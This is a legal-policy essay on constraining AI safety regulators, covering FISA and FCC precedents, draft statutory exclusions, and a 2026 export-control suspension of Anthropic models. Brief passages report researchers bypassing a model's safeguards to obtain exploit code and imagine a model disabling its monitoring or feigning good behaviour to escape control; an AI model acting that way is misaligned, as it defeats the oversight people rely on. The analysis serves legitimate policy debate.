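FISA, the foreign intelligence surveillance law, has a weaker exclusion. A judge may not treat an American as an agent of a foreign power "solely" because of activities that the First Amendment protects. Congress put the same limit on orders for business records under Section 215.

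The word "solely" has the same drawback here as in the sole purpose test for improper motives. The FBI may not watch an engineer solely for writing articles in praise of a foreign government. But it may count the articles against the engineer if it has another reason for suspicion, such as an unexplained trip abroad, even if it would never have noticed the trip without the articles.

The limit has stopped some requests that needed a judge's approval. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that the secret court had twice refused a Section 215 order because the supporting facts were weak and the request involved protected speech. The FBI then used the same facts to seek the information with national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval. The law on those letters contained the same exclusion, but it did little because the FBI could decide for itself whether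 it had complied.

### Broadcasting licences and the power of censorship

Section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks like the most direct exclusion. It begins with a disclaimer that nothing in the Act gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, "the power of censorship". It then forbids the FCC to adopt any regulation or condition that interferes with free speech on the air.

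Its legal effect is much smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission’s (FCC’s) Authority Over Broadcasters’ Programming* (2025) explains that in 1978 the Supreme Court read section 326 as a ban on scrutinising programmes before broadcast. The FCC may still consider past programmes when it decides whether a station serves the "public interest". It also has to judge some content to enforce rules on indecency and equal opportunities for election candidates, and its own policy against deliberately distorting the news.

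This narrow reading has left officials plenty of room to act, despite the broad words of section 326. On 16 January 2025 the FCC's staff dismissed a complaint that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris. Within three weeks, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, they had obtained the unedited transcript from CBS and reopened the complaint. CBS's parent company, which was waiting for the FCC to approve a merger, paid $16 million in July to settle President Trump's private lawsuit over the interview. The FCC approved the merger later that month. The buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS, although the FCC had not ordered anyone to change a programme.

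In September 2025 Carr turned to ABC after its late-night host, Jimmy Kimmel, made remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. According to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Carr said in an interview, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and warned of "additional work for the FCC" if companies did not act on Kimmel. ABC temporarily suspended the show after Carr criticised Kimmel's monologue, according to the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group. Carr had only made a remark in an interview, so ABC had no regulation or condition to challenge under section 326.

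On 28 April 2026, the day after President Trump called for Kimmel's firing, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for new licences within 30 days. Their existing licences had between two and a half and just over five years left. ABC says that until that week the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century.

The FCC's explanation did not mention programmes. Its lawyers wrote in *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) that the agency had spent a year investigating unlawful discrimination at ABC's owner, Disney, and that Disney's answers were deficient. An existing rule allows early renewals in aid of an investigation, and the stations could keep broadcasting in the meantime. A regulator does need some way to deal with a company that won't answer its questions.

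Carr then made this explanation harder to believe. In July ABC chose not to broadcast a presidential address live, and during the speech Trump called for the network to lose its licences. Carr said ABC's decision could count in the licence review (Reason, *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect*, 2026). ABC says it considered the risk of retaliation beforehand and streamed the speech online, which it would not ordinarily have done. If so, the pending review had already changed what ABC published.

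ABC sued in August, alleging retaliation in violation of the First Amendment. ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) cites section 326 on only two pages. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, of the federal trial court in Washington, stopped the review while the case continues. She wrote that it was "not a close case" and that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders" (Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The FCC called the ruling wrong on the facts and the law, and Carr says the agency will appeal (Butts (2026), in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

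Judge AliKhan barred the FCC from reviewing ABC's licences early, before any station had lost its licence. She found that the early proceedings alone could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", because the possible penalty was so extreme (Inquisitr, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026). TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, had warned the FCC that the process "could chill speech indefinitely" while bypassing the courts. An AI agency that opened a safety review and never finished it could put the same pressure on a developer.

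The Constitution has so far protected ABC better than section 326, the exclusion Congress wrote for this danger. Congress could repair the section with an amendment suggested by the Congressional Research Service, which would bar the FCC from considering past programmes, or particular kinds such as political commentary, when it renews, revokes or transfers a licence. The amendment would name the decisions that give the FCC leverage, whereas the present wording names only "censorship", which officials can deny.

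### Threats that nobody carries out

The Supreme Court dealt with informal pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and told them about legal violations in their business. She allegedly offered to overlook violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Her department also sent insurers and banks letters urging them to reconsider their ties with the NRA.

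The justices unanimously let the lawsuit go ahead. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and to enforce insurance law, but no official may "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted by ABC). Officials can't do this through a third party either. Judges consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

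*Vullo* matters to AI companies because a regulator could pressure a developer indirectly, through the cloud company that runs its models or the insurer that covers it. New York has placed its new AI office in the department that Vullo once ran.

A threat can therefore be unlawful even if the official never carries it out. But somebody has to sue, and both Lloyd's and ABC found it easier to comply at first. The NRA could quote public letters and settlements, whereas a developer threatened by telephone would have no such documents to quote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

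### Pathogen instructions

Written instructions for growing a pathogen are both speech and part of a weapon. American courts faced this problem in 1979, when the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article drew on public sources and combined technical detail with an argument against official secrecy. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

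A ban on every "content-based" test would disable a safety agency in this area. The Supreme Court's definition of the term can include laws that regulate speech by its function or purpose. In the TikTok case, the Court gave the example of the ban on material support for terrorist groups, which can cover training. A rule about pathogen instructions might well count as content-based too. Such a rule could survive a constitutional challenge, since the Court upheld the material support ban in 2010, but a statute that simply copied the constitutional phrase might bar the agency from making its most important finding.

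A better criterion is whether the model's help works. Biologists can test this by following its instructions with a harmless substitute organism, or by checking each step against what experts know. The result should be the same whether the answer begins with a patriotic poem or an anarchist manifesto. This suggests that a judge could test any finding by reversing the opinion in the output, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the finding changes.

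### Persuasion and manipulation

The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks, and the danger is plausible. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people across 707 political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The reversal test only partly works for persuasiveness. An agency can measure persuasiveness without taking sides by having a model argue for a tax rise with one group and against it with another. But the harm consists of changed beliefs, and somebody has to decide which changes are harmful. A minister who loses a policy debate will be tempted to call the other side's arguments manipulative.

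The method of persuasion is easier to judge than the message. For example, a model may pose as a neighbour, hide that it is a machine or conceal who is paying for its arguments. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach by banning AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

Even so, a statute should not allow a halt over persuasion. Such a halt, if mistaken, could silence one side just before an election, whereas wrongly halting a model over a supposed weapon costs a company money. A safety agency can still demand measurements of deceptive methods and publish them. But if a model did deceive millions of voters, the agency could only warn them and leave any prosecution to the police.

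### Ideological bias as a defect

Officials have already treated chatbots' political answers as a regulatory matter. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked President Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer-protection law and suggested the answers were deceptive. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The government has more freedom to choose as a buyer than as a regulator, but a regulator could use the order's terms.

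China has gone much further. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard lists violations of those values first among its safety risks. Under that standard, before developers offer a model to the public, they test whether it refuses enough forbidden questions. Western tests for weapons knowledge use a very similar method, so an agency can't show that it is staying out of politics just by testing rigorously.

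A power to halt dangerous models is the wrong remedy for political bias. A model that leans left or right when it discusses tax policy is doing what newspapers do. Its users may reasonably want to know about the lean, and researchers can measure it. Bias can also cause real harm, as when a model rejects job applicants because of their religion, but discrimination law can deal with such decisions without judging anyone's opinions.

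### A draft exclusion

A statute that already lists its dangers, like the closely drafted suspension power above, could add this:

> (1) An official must not use a power under this Act, threaten to use it or offer not to use it because of:
>
> (a) an opinion in a model's output, or any political, religious or ideological leaning in it; or
>
> (b) anything the developer, its owners or its staff have said, published or argued in court.
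>
> (2) The Agency may find that a model helps with a listed weapon or attack, but only from tests of whether the help works. The finding must not depend on any opinion in the output.
>
> (3) The Agency must not suspend a model because it is persuasive. It may require the developer to measure and report how often the model hides that it is a machine or whom it is working for.
>
> (4) The Agency may use statements by a developer or a model as evidence of what the model can do.
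>
> (5) If the developer shows that a matter in (1) played a substantial part in a decision or threat, the court must set the decision or threat aside unless the Agency proves that it would have acted the same way without that matter.
>
> (6) An official who contacts a developer or its suppliers about opinions in a model's output must keep a written record and send the developer a copy.

This draft lets the agency suspend a model that gives working instructions for a pathogen, whatever else it says, but not one that merely writes an essay welcoming a plague. Missouri's demand would have been unlawful if Bailey had made it under this Act, though the draft would not affect his consumer-protection powers.

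Subsection (4) exists because a maker's statements can be legitimate evidence. If a chief executive tells a conference that the company's newest model can design viruses, the agency should be able to investigate that claim, but it must ignore any insult to the minister in the same speech.

The last two subsections respond to weaknesses in the older exclusions. Subsection (5) avoids FISA's word "solely" and adopts the burden shift from *Mt. Healthy*. Subsection (6) gives a developer a record to rely on instead of only the memory of a telephone call, although an official willing to make an improper threat may also be willing not to record it.

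### Can anyone hold the line?

Sceptics can argue that capability and content are the same thing in a language model. The model acts only by producing text or code, and a tester has to read that output to score it. The usual remedy is to train the model to refuse, which changes what it says, and developers choose the refusals partly according to their values. On this view, an agency that demands a safer model is always demanding different speech, and the wording of the statute only obscures this.

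Models that might escape human control are the hardest case. Suppose a model tells testers that AI systems should not have to obey people. This is an opinion that human philosophers also hold, but it may also be a sign that the model will resist being switched off. Under the draft, the agency could treat the remark as a reason to test further, but it could suspend the model only after finding that it had tried to evade control, for example by disabling its monitoring during a test. Some safety researchers would find that too slow, because a capable model might behave well until it had a real opportunity to escape.

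The reversal test also fails when an opinion is part of the harm. If a model recruits people for a terrorist group, reversing its opinion turns it into a model that talks them out of joining. The draft gives the agency no power to suspend the recruiting model, so the state would have to rely on criminal law. A legislature could add recruitment for listed terrorist groups as a separate danger, but then officials who wanted to silence a protest movement would try to add that movement to the list.

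No wording will sort every output correctly, as the sceptics say, but most of the cases that worry opponents of safety powers are clear. A judge can readily see that a ranking of presidents is not a weapon, and that a working recipe for nerve gas is more than an opinion. Without an exclusion, the judge might still have to accept a minister's claim that the ranking endangers public safety. An exclusion requires the minister to find scientists who will testify to a danger that would remain if the ranking were reversed.

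## When a limited power is bypassed through a broader one

A minister who can't find those scientists can use a different law instead of the safety statute. One statute's limits don't normally apply to another, so drafting a safety power tightly may only make an older, looser power more attractive. The Trump administration switched laws this way when it rebuilt its tariffs, and so did the FBI when it turned to national security letters. Something similar happened to an AI company in June 2026, although the limited power in that case was a voluntary scheme set up by the president, not a statute.

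### A voluntary scheme and its disclaimer

President Trump almost didn't sign Executive Order 14409. The White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime.

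The leaked draft already contained a clause disclaiming licensing. Sacks and a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, had pushed for it, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Some officials wanted to make the review compulsory, but they lost. The version Trump signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days of early access instead of the 90 first planned.

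The disclaimer in section 3(c) begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and then lists compulsory licensing, preclearance and permits for AI models. Sections 5(a) and 5(c) of the Federal Register text drew less attention. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and section 5(c) prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court.

NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks telling the public that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, read it the same way. But the clause only declines to authorise licensing under section 3, and ten days later the government used a power from outside that section.

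### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about the researchers' report.

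At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would switch both models off for every customer, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

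Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick's stated reason matched the regulation. He said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

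Neither ground fits well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Also, a person abroad who types a question into Fable probably has not received an export, because they get an answer and never see the model itself. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within that law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

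The government's best reply is that a rival laboratory could use distillation, training its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy to the rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That rule does not cover the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face.

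The letter also let Commerce skip some procedural steps. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

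### Getting the models back

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day, nineteen days after the letter.

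In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW adds that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government expanded access to its most advanced models before release, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. The early access is close to what the executive order had invited developers to give voluntarily. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it made this promise to an official who had just shut down its best products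 and could do so again.

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI, without sending a letter, to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to do this before a release. The next day OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Fortune (2026), it described its own position as voluntary. The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration had approved it (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

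### Was this licensing?

Lutnick's letter did literally impose a licence requirement, but only for exports. Whether the United States had a licensing system for releasing AI models depends on what would happen to a developer that didn't ask first. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler roughly this question in July. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. The scheme is hard to call voluntary, since Kessler is the head of export control and described export controls as the consequence of staying out of it.

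Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had reached the same view within days of the letter. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he wrote that developers in practice needed "an explicit green light from the government now", although the order and officials' public statements had suggested that Anthropic could go ahead. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

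Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. He is certain that OpenAI noticed what had happened to Anthropic. He offers no direct evidence that this is why OpenAI agreed, but it did so only two weeks later.

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objects that the government applied an unpublished rule to Anthropic, so no developer could have planned around it. He also argues that if advanced cyber capabilities were the problem, other companies with similar models should have received letters too. None is known to have received one, and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's supply-chain designation.

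The government's defenders make a serious case for using the controls. Sacks says, in Rozenshtein's summary, that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a grave flaw, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that an unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. The voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, and no statute let anyone halt a dangerous model.

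Export lawyers also consider it normal to control something intangible. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument that a model useful to both civilians and attackers is exactly what the export regime exists to govern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* concludes that private, one-off orders may have been Commerce's only option unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. Even some critics of the shutdown thought the danger was real. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called the shutdown reckless but was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings.

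Anthropic has published more about the facts than the government has. It reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the Amazon technique added little danger. But Anthropic is not a neutral source, and it had two weeks to run those tests, while officials had to decide much faster.

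The order was also a clumsy way to improve safety. Rozenshtein pointed out that it could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. Allied governments lost a tool that many were already using to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The government's strongest argument is that it had no better legal tool, which is also a reason to create one. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. But even if Congress had already enacted such a process, requiring a technical panel and a written finding, Lutnick could still have chosen export law, which required neither and exempts such orders from most ordinary court review.

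### What a disclaimer does in law

A disclaimer clause settles whether a particular provision grants a particular power. If Lutnick had cited section 3 of the executive order as authority for the letter, the disclaimer would have defeated his claim. But he cited the Export Control Reform Act, which the disclaimer does not mention and section 5(a) leaves intact. Even an outright ban on licensing would have been weak in an executive order, because a president can revoke one at any time.

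Disclaimers still have a modest use. They stop an agency from reading a broad power into a narrow duty, for example by arguing that an instruction to "design" a framework lets it make the framework compulsory. Judges may also treat them as evidence of what the drafters intended.

In 1972 the Supreme Court examined a related clause in the 1968 wiretapping law, which provided that nothing in the law limited the president's constitutional power to protect the country. The Nixon administration argued that this clause confirmed its power to tap the phones of domestic radicals without a warrant. In *United States v. United States District Court*, the Court held that the clause granted nothing and that Congress had "simply left presidential powers where it found them". It then held that the Constitution required a warrant. Although the 2026 clause disclaims a grant of power rather than a limit on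 one, it also leaves the rest of the law as it was.

### FISA's "exclusive means"

When Congress passed FISA in 1978, it repealed the 1968 clause and adopted an exclusivity clause, which made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance as FISA defines it. Congress also made it a crime for officials to conduct such surveillance except as "authorized by statute".

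In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without FISA orders if it suspected one of the parties had links to al-Qaeda. The *New York Times* revealed this to the public in December 2005.

Government lawyers made two arguments for getting around the clause. John Yoo, of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, acknowledged in a secret memo of November 2001 that FISA purported to be exclusive, but argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally infringe the president's powers. The Department later relied more on a statutory argument, which it published in January 2006. A week after the September 2001 attacks, Congress had authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The Department argued that spying on the enemy is a normal part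 of war, so this resolution was itself a statute that authorised the surveillance.

The statutory argument relied on the exception Congress had made for surveillance "authorized by statute". It had a serious weakness, because FISA already allowed surveillance without court orders for only fifteen days after a declaration of war. Congress is unlikely to have removed that limit through a resolution that never mentioned surveillance. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales also conceded that the administration had discussed amending FISA with some members of Congress, who advised that this would be difficult if not impossible. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a case about military trials, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument based on the same resolution.

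The clause therefore failed to stop the programme for more than five years. In January 2007 the administration placed the surveillance under the secret court's orders. An appeals court threw out the leading challenge because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their messages, and no appeals court decided whether the original programme was legal.

Congress strengthened the clause in 2008. An exception now requires an "express statutory authorization" for surveillance, so a general resolution on military force is no longer enough. Yoo's constitutional argument can still be made, because no statute can remove a power that the Constitution gives the president alone. The clause also covers only what FISA defines as electronic surveillance, which leaves out most interception carried out abroad.

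### Why an express prohibition matters

Congress drafted the 1978 clause with an earlier case in mind. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held it unlawful by six votes to three, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that courts have relied on ever since.

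Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the government must show that the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot take away.

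Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category even though no statute expressly banned it. Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947 and had provided other ways to deal with strikes. But judges sometimes read Congress's silence as consent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. An express prohibition makes it much harder for a court to infer such consent.

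Lutnick claimed to be in the first category, since he relied on a statute. If export law doesn't cover access to a model, his order would probably belong in the second, and the government could argue that Congress knew about the danger and had not objected. An exclusivity clause in a statute could move the case into the third category, but the disclaimer in the executive order can't, because it expresses the president's wishes, not Congress's.

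The president sometimes wins even against an act of Congress. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law on how passports describe Jerusalem because the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognise foreign governments. It is hard to find a comparable presidential power over software that an American company offers to the public.

### Closing the other routes

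An exclusivity clause for the suspension power drafted earlier might read:

> (1) This Act is the exclusive means by which a federal agency may stop, delay or restrict the release or operation of an AI model because of what the model can do.
>
> (2) An order under any other law counts as such a restriction, whatever its stated purpose, if the developer cannot reasonably comply without withdrawing the model from the public in the United States.
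>
> (3) Only an Act of Congress that expressly authorises restrictions on AI models creates an exception.

Subsection (2) would have covered Lutnick's letter without requiring proof of his motive. Commerce could still stop a developer from sending a model's weights to a foreign army, because the developer could obey that order and keep serving customers at home. Subsection (3) copies the 2008 repair to FISA. It would prevent officials from relying on a vague existing statute, but it can't bind a later Congress. The Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that Congress may depart from such a rule by implication.

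The objection is that an exclusivity clause would stop the government from using other laws against dangers the safety statute omits. In the earlier example, thousands of copies of a model could bring down the electricity grid. If the statute didn't list that danger, no agency could halt the model under another law. FISA suggests a partial answer. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve surveillance at once and apply to the court afterwards, originally within 24 hours and now within seven days. An AI statute that closes the other routes needs a similar provision, such as a short suspension for unlisted dangers on the same scale. Without one, an official facing a real emergency would probably break the law, and many people would approve.

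Congress could instead amend the broader statutes. The Atlantic Council proposes letting the export control bureau restrict a model only after a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. It would also require a finding of broad, ongoing harm before any emergency order against a widely used product. Congressional committees would receive that finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

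These limits are sensible, but Congress would have to add them to every law an official might use. The Harvard Law Review essay considers two other possible legal bases for the Fable order, IEEPA and an emergency order on communications technology, and finds both weaker than export law. Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Congress may also widen a power while trying to clarify it. The House's bill on remote access would resolve the main legal doubt about Lutnick's letter in the government's favour.

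Conner's proposal avoids the search through the statute book by requiring disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on an AI model, "regardless of the authority used". The government would keep its broader powers but gain much less by switching to them. However, the same duties would apply to urgent or secret measures, including some that have little to do with AI safety, such as sanctions on a hostile state's developers. Officials would also argue about what counts as a restriction. For example, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request, so a rule that covered only orders would not have applied.

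An agency can use its purchasing to put pressure on a developer without ordering it to do anything. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes three ways procurement could make the voluntary review compulsory. Congress could require it for products the government buys, the White House could write it into purchasing policy, or individual agencies could, without any new rule, give bidders credit for taking part. The requirement can also reach companies that never deal with the government, because contractors pass their obligations on to their suppliers. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and eventually was written into law.

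A flat ban on using procurement for safety would go too far. An agency that plans to run a model on its own networks has good reason to want it tested, and Tillipman notes that most agencies can't do the testing themselves. Congress could allow an agency to require tests of the model it is buying, but forbid it to reward or penalise a developer for when or to whom the developer releases a model outside government. That would separate the government's interests as a customer from its interests as a regulator in most cases. The rule would be hard to enforce when officials score bids, because they weigh many factors and a small preference can decide the contract. A losing bidder can challenge the published criteria and the evaluation, but may have no way to challenge a classified benchmark that they rely on.

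## Public reporting of every use

The public learned of Lutnick's private export letter because Anthropic announced it. A more timid company might have withdrawn its models and blamed a technical fault. A legislature can avoid relying on companies for disclosure by requiring officials to publish a record whenever they use an AI safety power.

A duty to publish can deter misuse, because an official who has to sign a public explanation must first think of a defensible one. It gives legislators facts when they decide whether to renew or change the power. It can also give a developer evidence for the but-for test, since otherwise the agency may be the only party that knows how it treated rivals with similar models.

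Reporting can't stop an order on the day it takes effect, though, and it misses pressure that officials never write down. Publicity also doesn't embarrass every official. Carr, for example, threatened ABC's owners in an interview. Reports achieve little if nobody follows them up, as happened with the identical letters about Anthropic that Hegseth sent to Congress.

### Four designs

Suppose an agency finds similar weaknesses in five models. It suspends one, whose developer is suing the government, and sends the other four developers a warning.

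If the law requires only yearly totals, the agency can publish "one suspension, four warnings", and readers can't tell whether any of those actions was improper. Totals take little work to compile and give away few secrets. They are more useful for powers that officials use thousands of times a year, such as the FBI's Section 702 searches, because a sudden rise prompts questions. An AI agency might halt only one or two models a year, too few for a change in the total to reveal much.

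Reporting each use requires the agency to name the five models and state what it found and did in each case. A journalist could then see that the findings were similar in all five cases but the outcome was very different in one.

Notifying the people affected adds little for the suspended developer, who already knows about the suspension. It matters more for people who would not otherwise know, such as customers whose conversations an inspector copied. But each person learns only about their own case, so the developer would not find out about the four warnings.

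Outside auditors can read the agency's files, where they might find an email about punishing the developer. They can also check whether the agency's reports are true and complete. But they usually arrive months or years later and look only at a sample, and they need somebody else to act on their findings.

### A report on every wiretap

American law has required a report on each criminal wiretap since 1968. Under section 2519 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, judges and prosecutors report separately to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Each January, judges report every order that expired and every application they refused in the previous year. Each report must include the offence, the length of the surveillance and any extensions, the agency, the officer who applied and the person who approved the application.

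In March, prosecutors supply the same facts and add roughly how many people the officers overheard, how often the conversations were incriminating, what the wiretap cost, and how many arrests, trials and convictions followed. They also report the number of requests to exclude the evidence and the number that judges granted. The Office reports to Congress in June. The people named in an order normally get notice within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge postpones the notice.

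The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 wiretaps, 24% fewer than in 2024. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 to 416, which the agency attributed to having cleared a historic backlog of cases in 2024. Anyone who saw only the national total might have concluded that judges had become stricter.

The detail has informed at least one policy debate. In 2016 the Obama administration was claiming that encryption increasingly obstructed investigations. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) reported that state wiretaps in which officers encountered encryption had fallen from 22 to seven. In 2025 officers encountered it in 525 state and federal wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them, so the same statistic now supports the police side of the debate.

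The reports have serious gaps. The law firm Zuckerman notes complaints that they are outdated and incomplete, partly because prosecutors often file late or not at all. It adds that nobody else regularly publishes such an account. The reports also omit foreign intelligence surveillance and orders issued with the consent of one party to the conversation, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). For 2025, the Administrative Office had no prosecutor's report on 329 wiretaps. Some prosecutors may have delayed filing to protect ongoing investigations.

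But the Office knew that those 329 reports were missing, because judges had reported the same wiretaps. This double filing is the feature most worth copying. In an AI statute, the agency and the developer could each file a notice of the same order, and anyone could compare the two sets of notices.

### National security letters

The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records from phone companies, banks, internet providers and credit agencies without a judge's approval. It has usually been able to forbid the company to tell the customer. A 1978 law gave bank customers advance notice of federal requests for their records and a chance to object, but Congress made an exception for these letters in 1986. In 2001 the PATRIOT Act loosened the standard so that the records only had to be "relevant" to an investigation, and it let the heads of all 56 FBI field offices sign the letters.

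Because no judge approved national security letters and the people whose records were sought were not notified, Congress relied on totals to monitor their use. Twice a year, the Justice Department sent Congress classified figures for three of the five kinds of letter. In its first public report, in April 2006, the Department counted 9,254 requests about Americans for 2005. The FBI's own data showed about 47,000 requests of all kinds that year, up from about 8,500 in 2000. The public figure omitted requests about foreigners, requests for the names behind phone numbers and email accounts, and requests for full credit reports.

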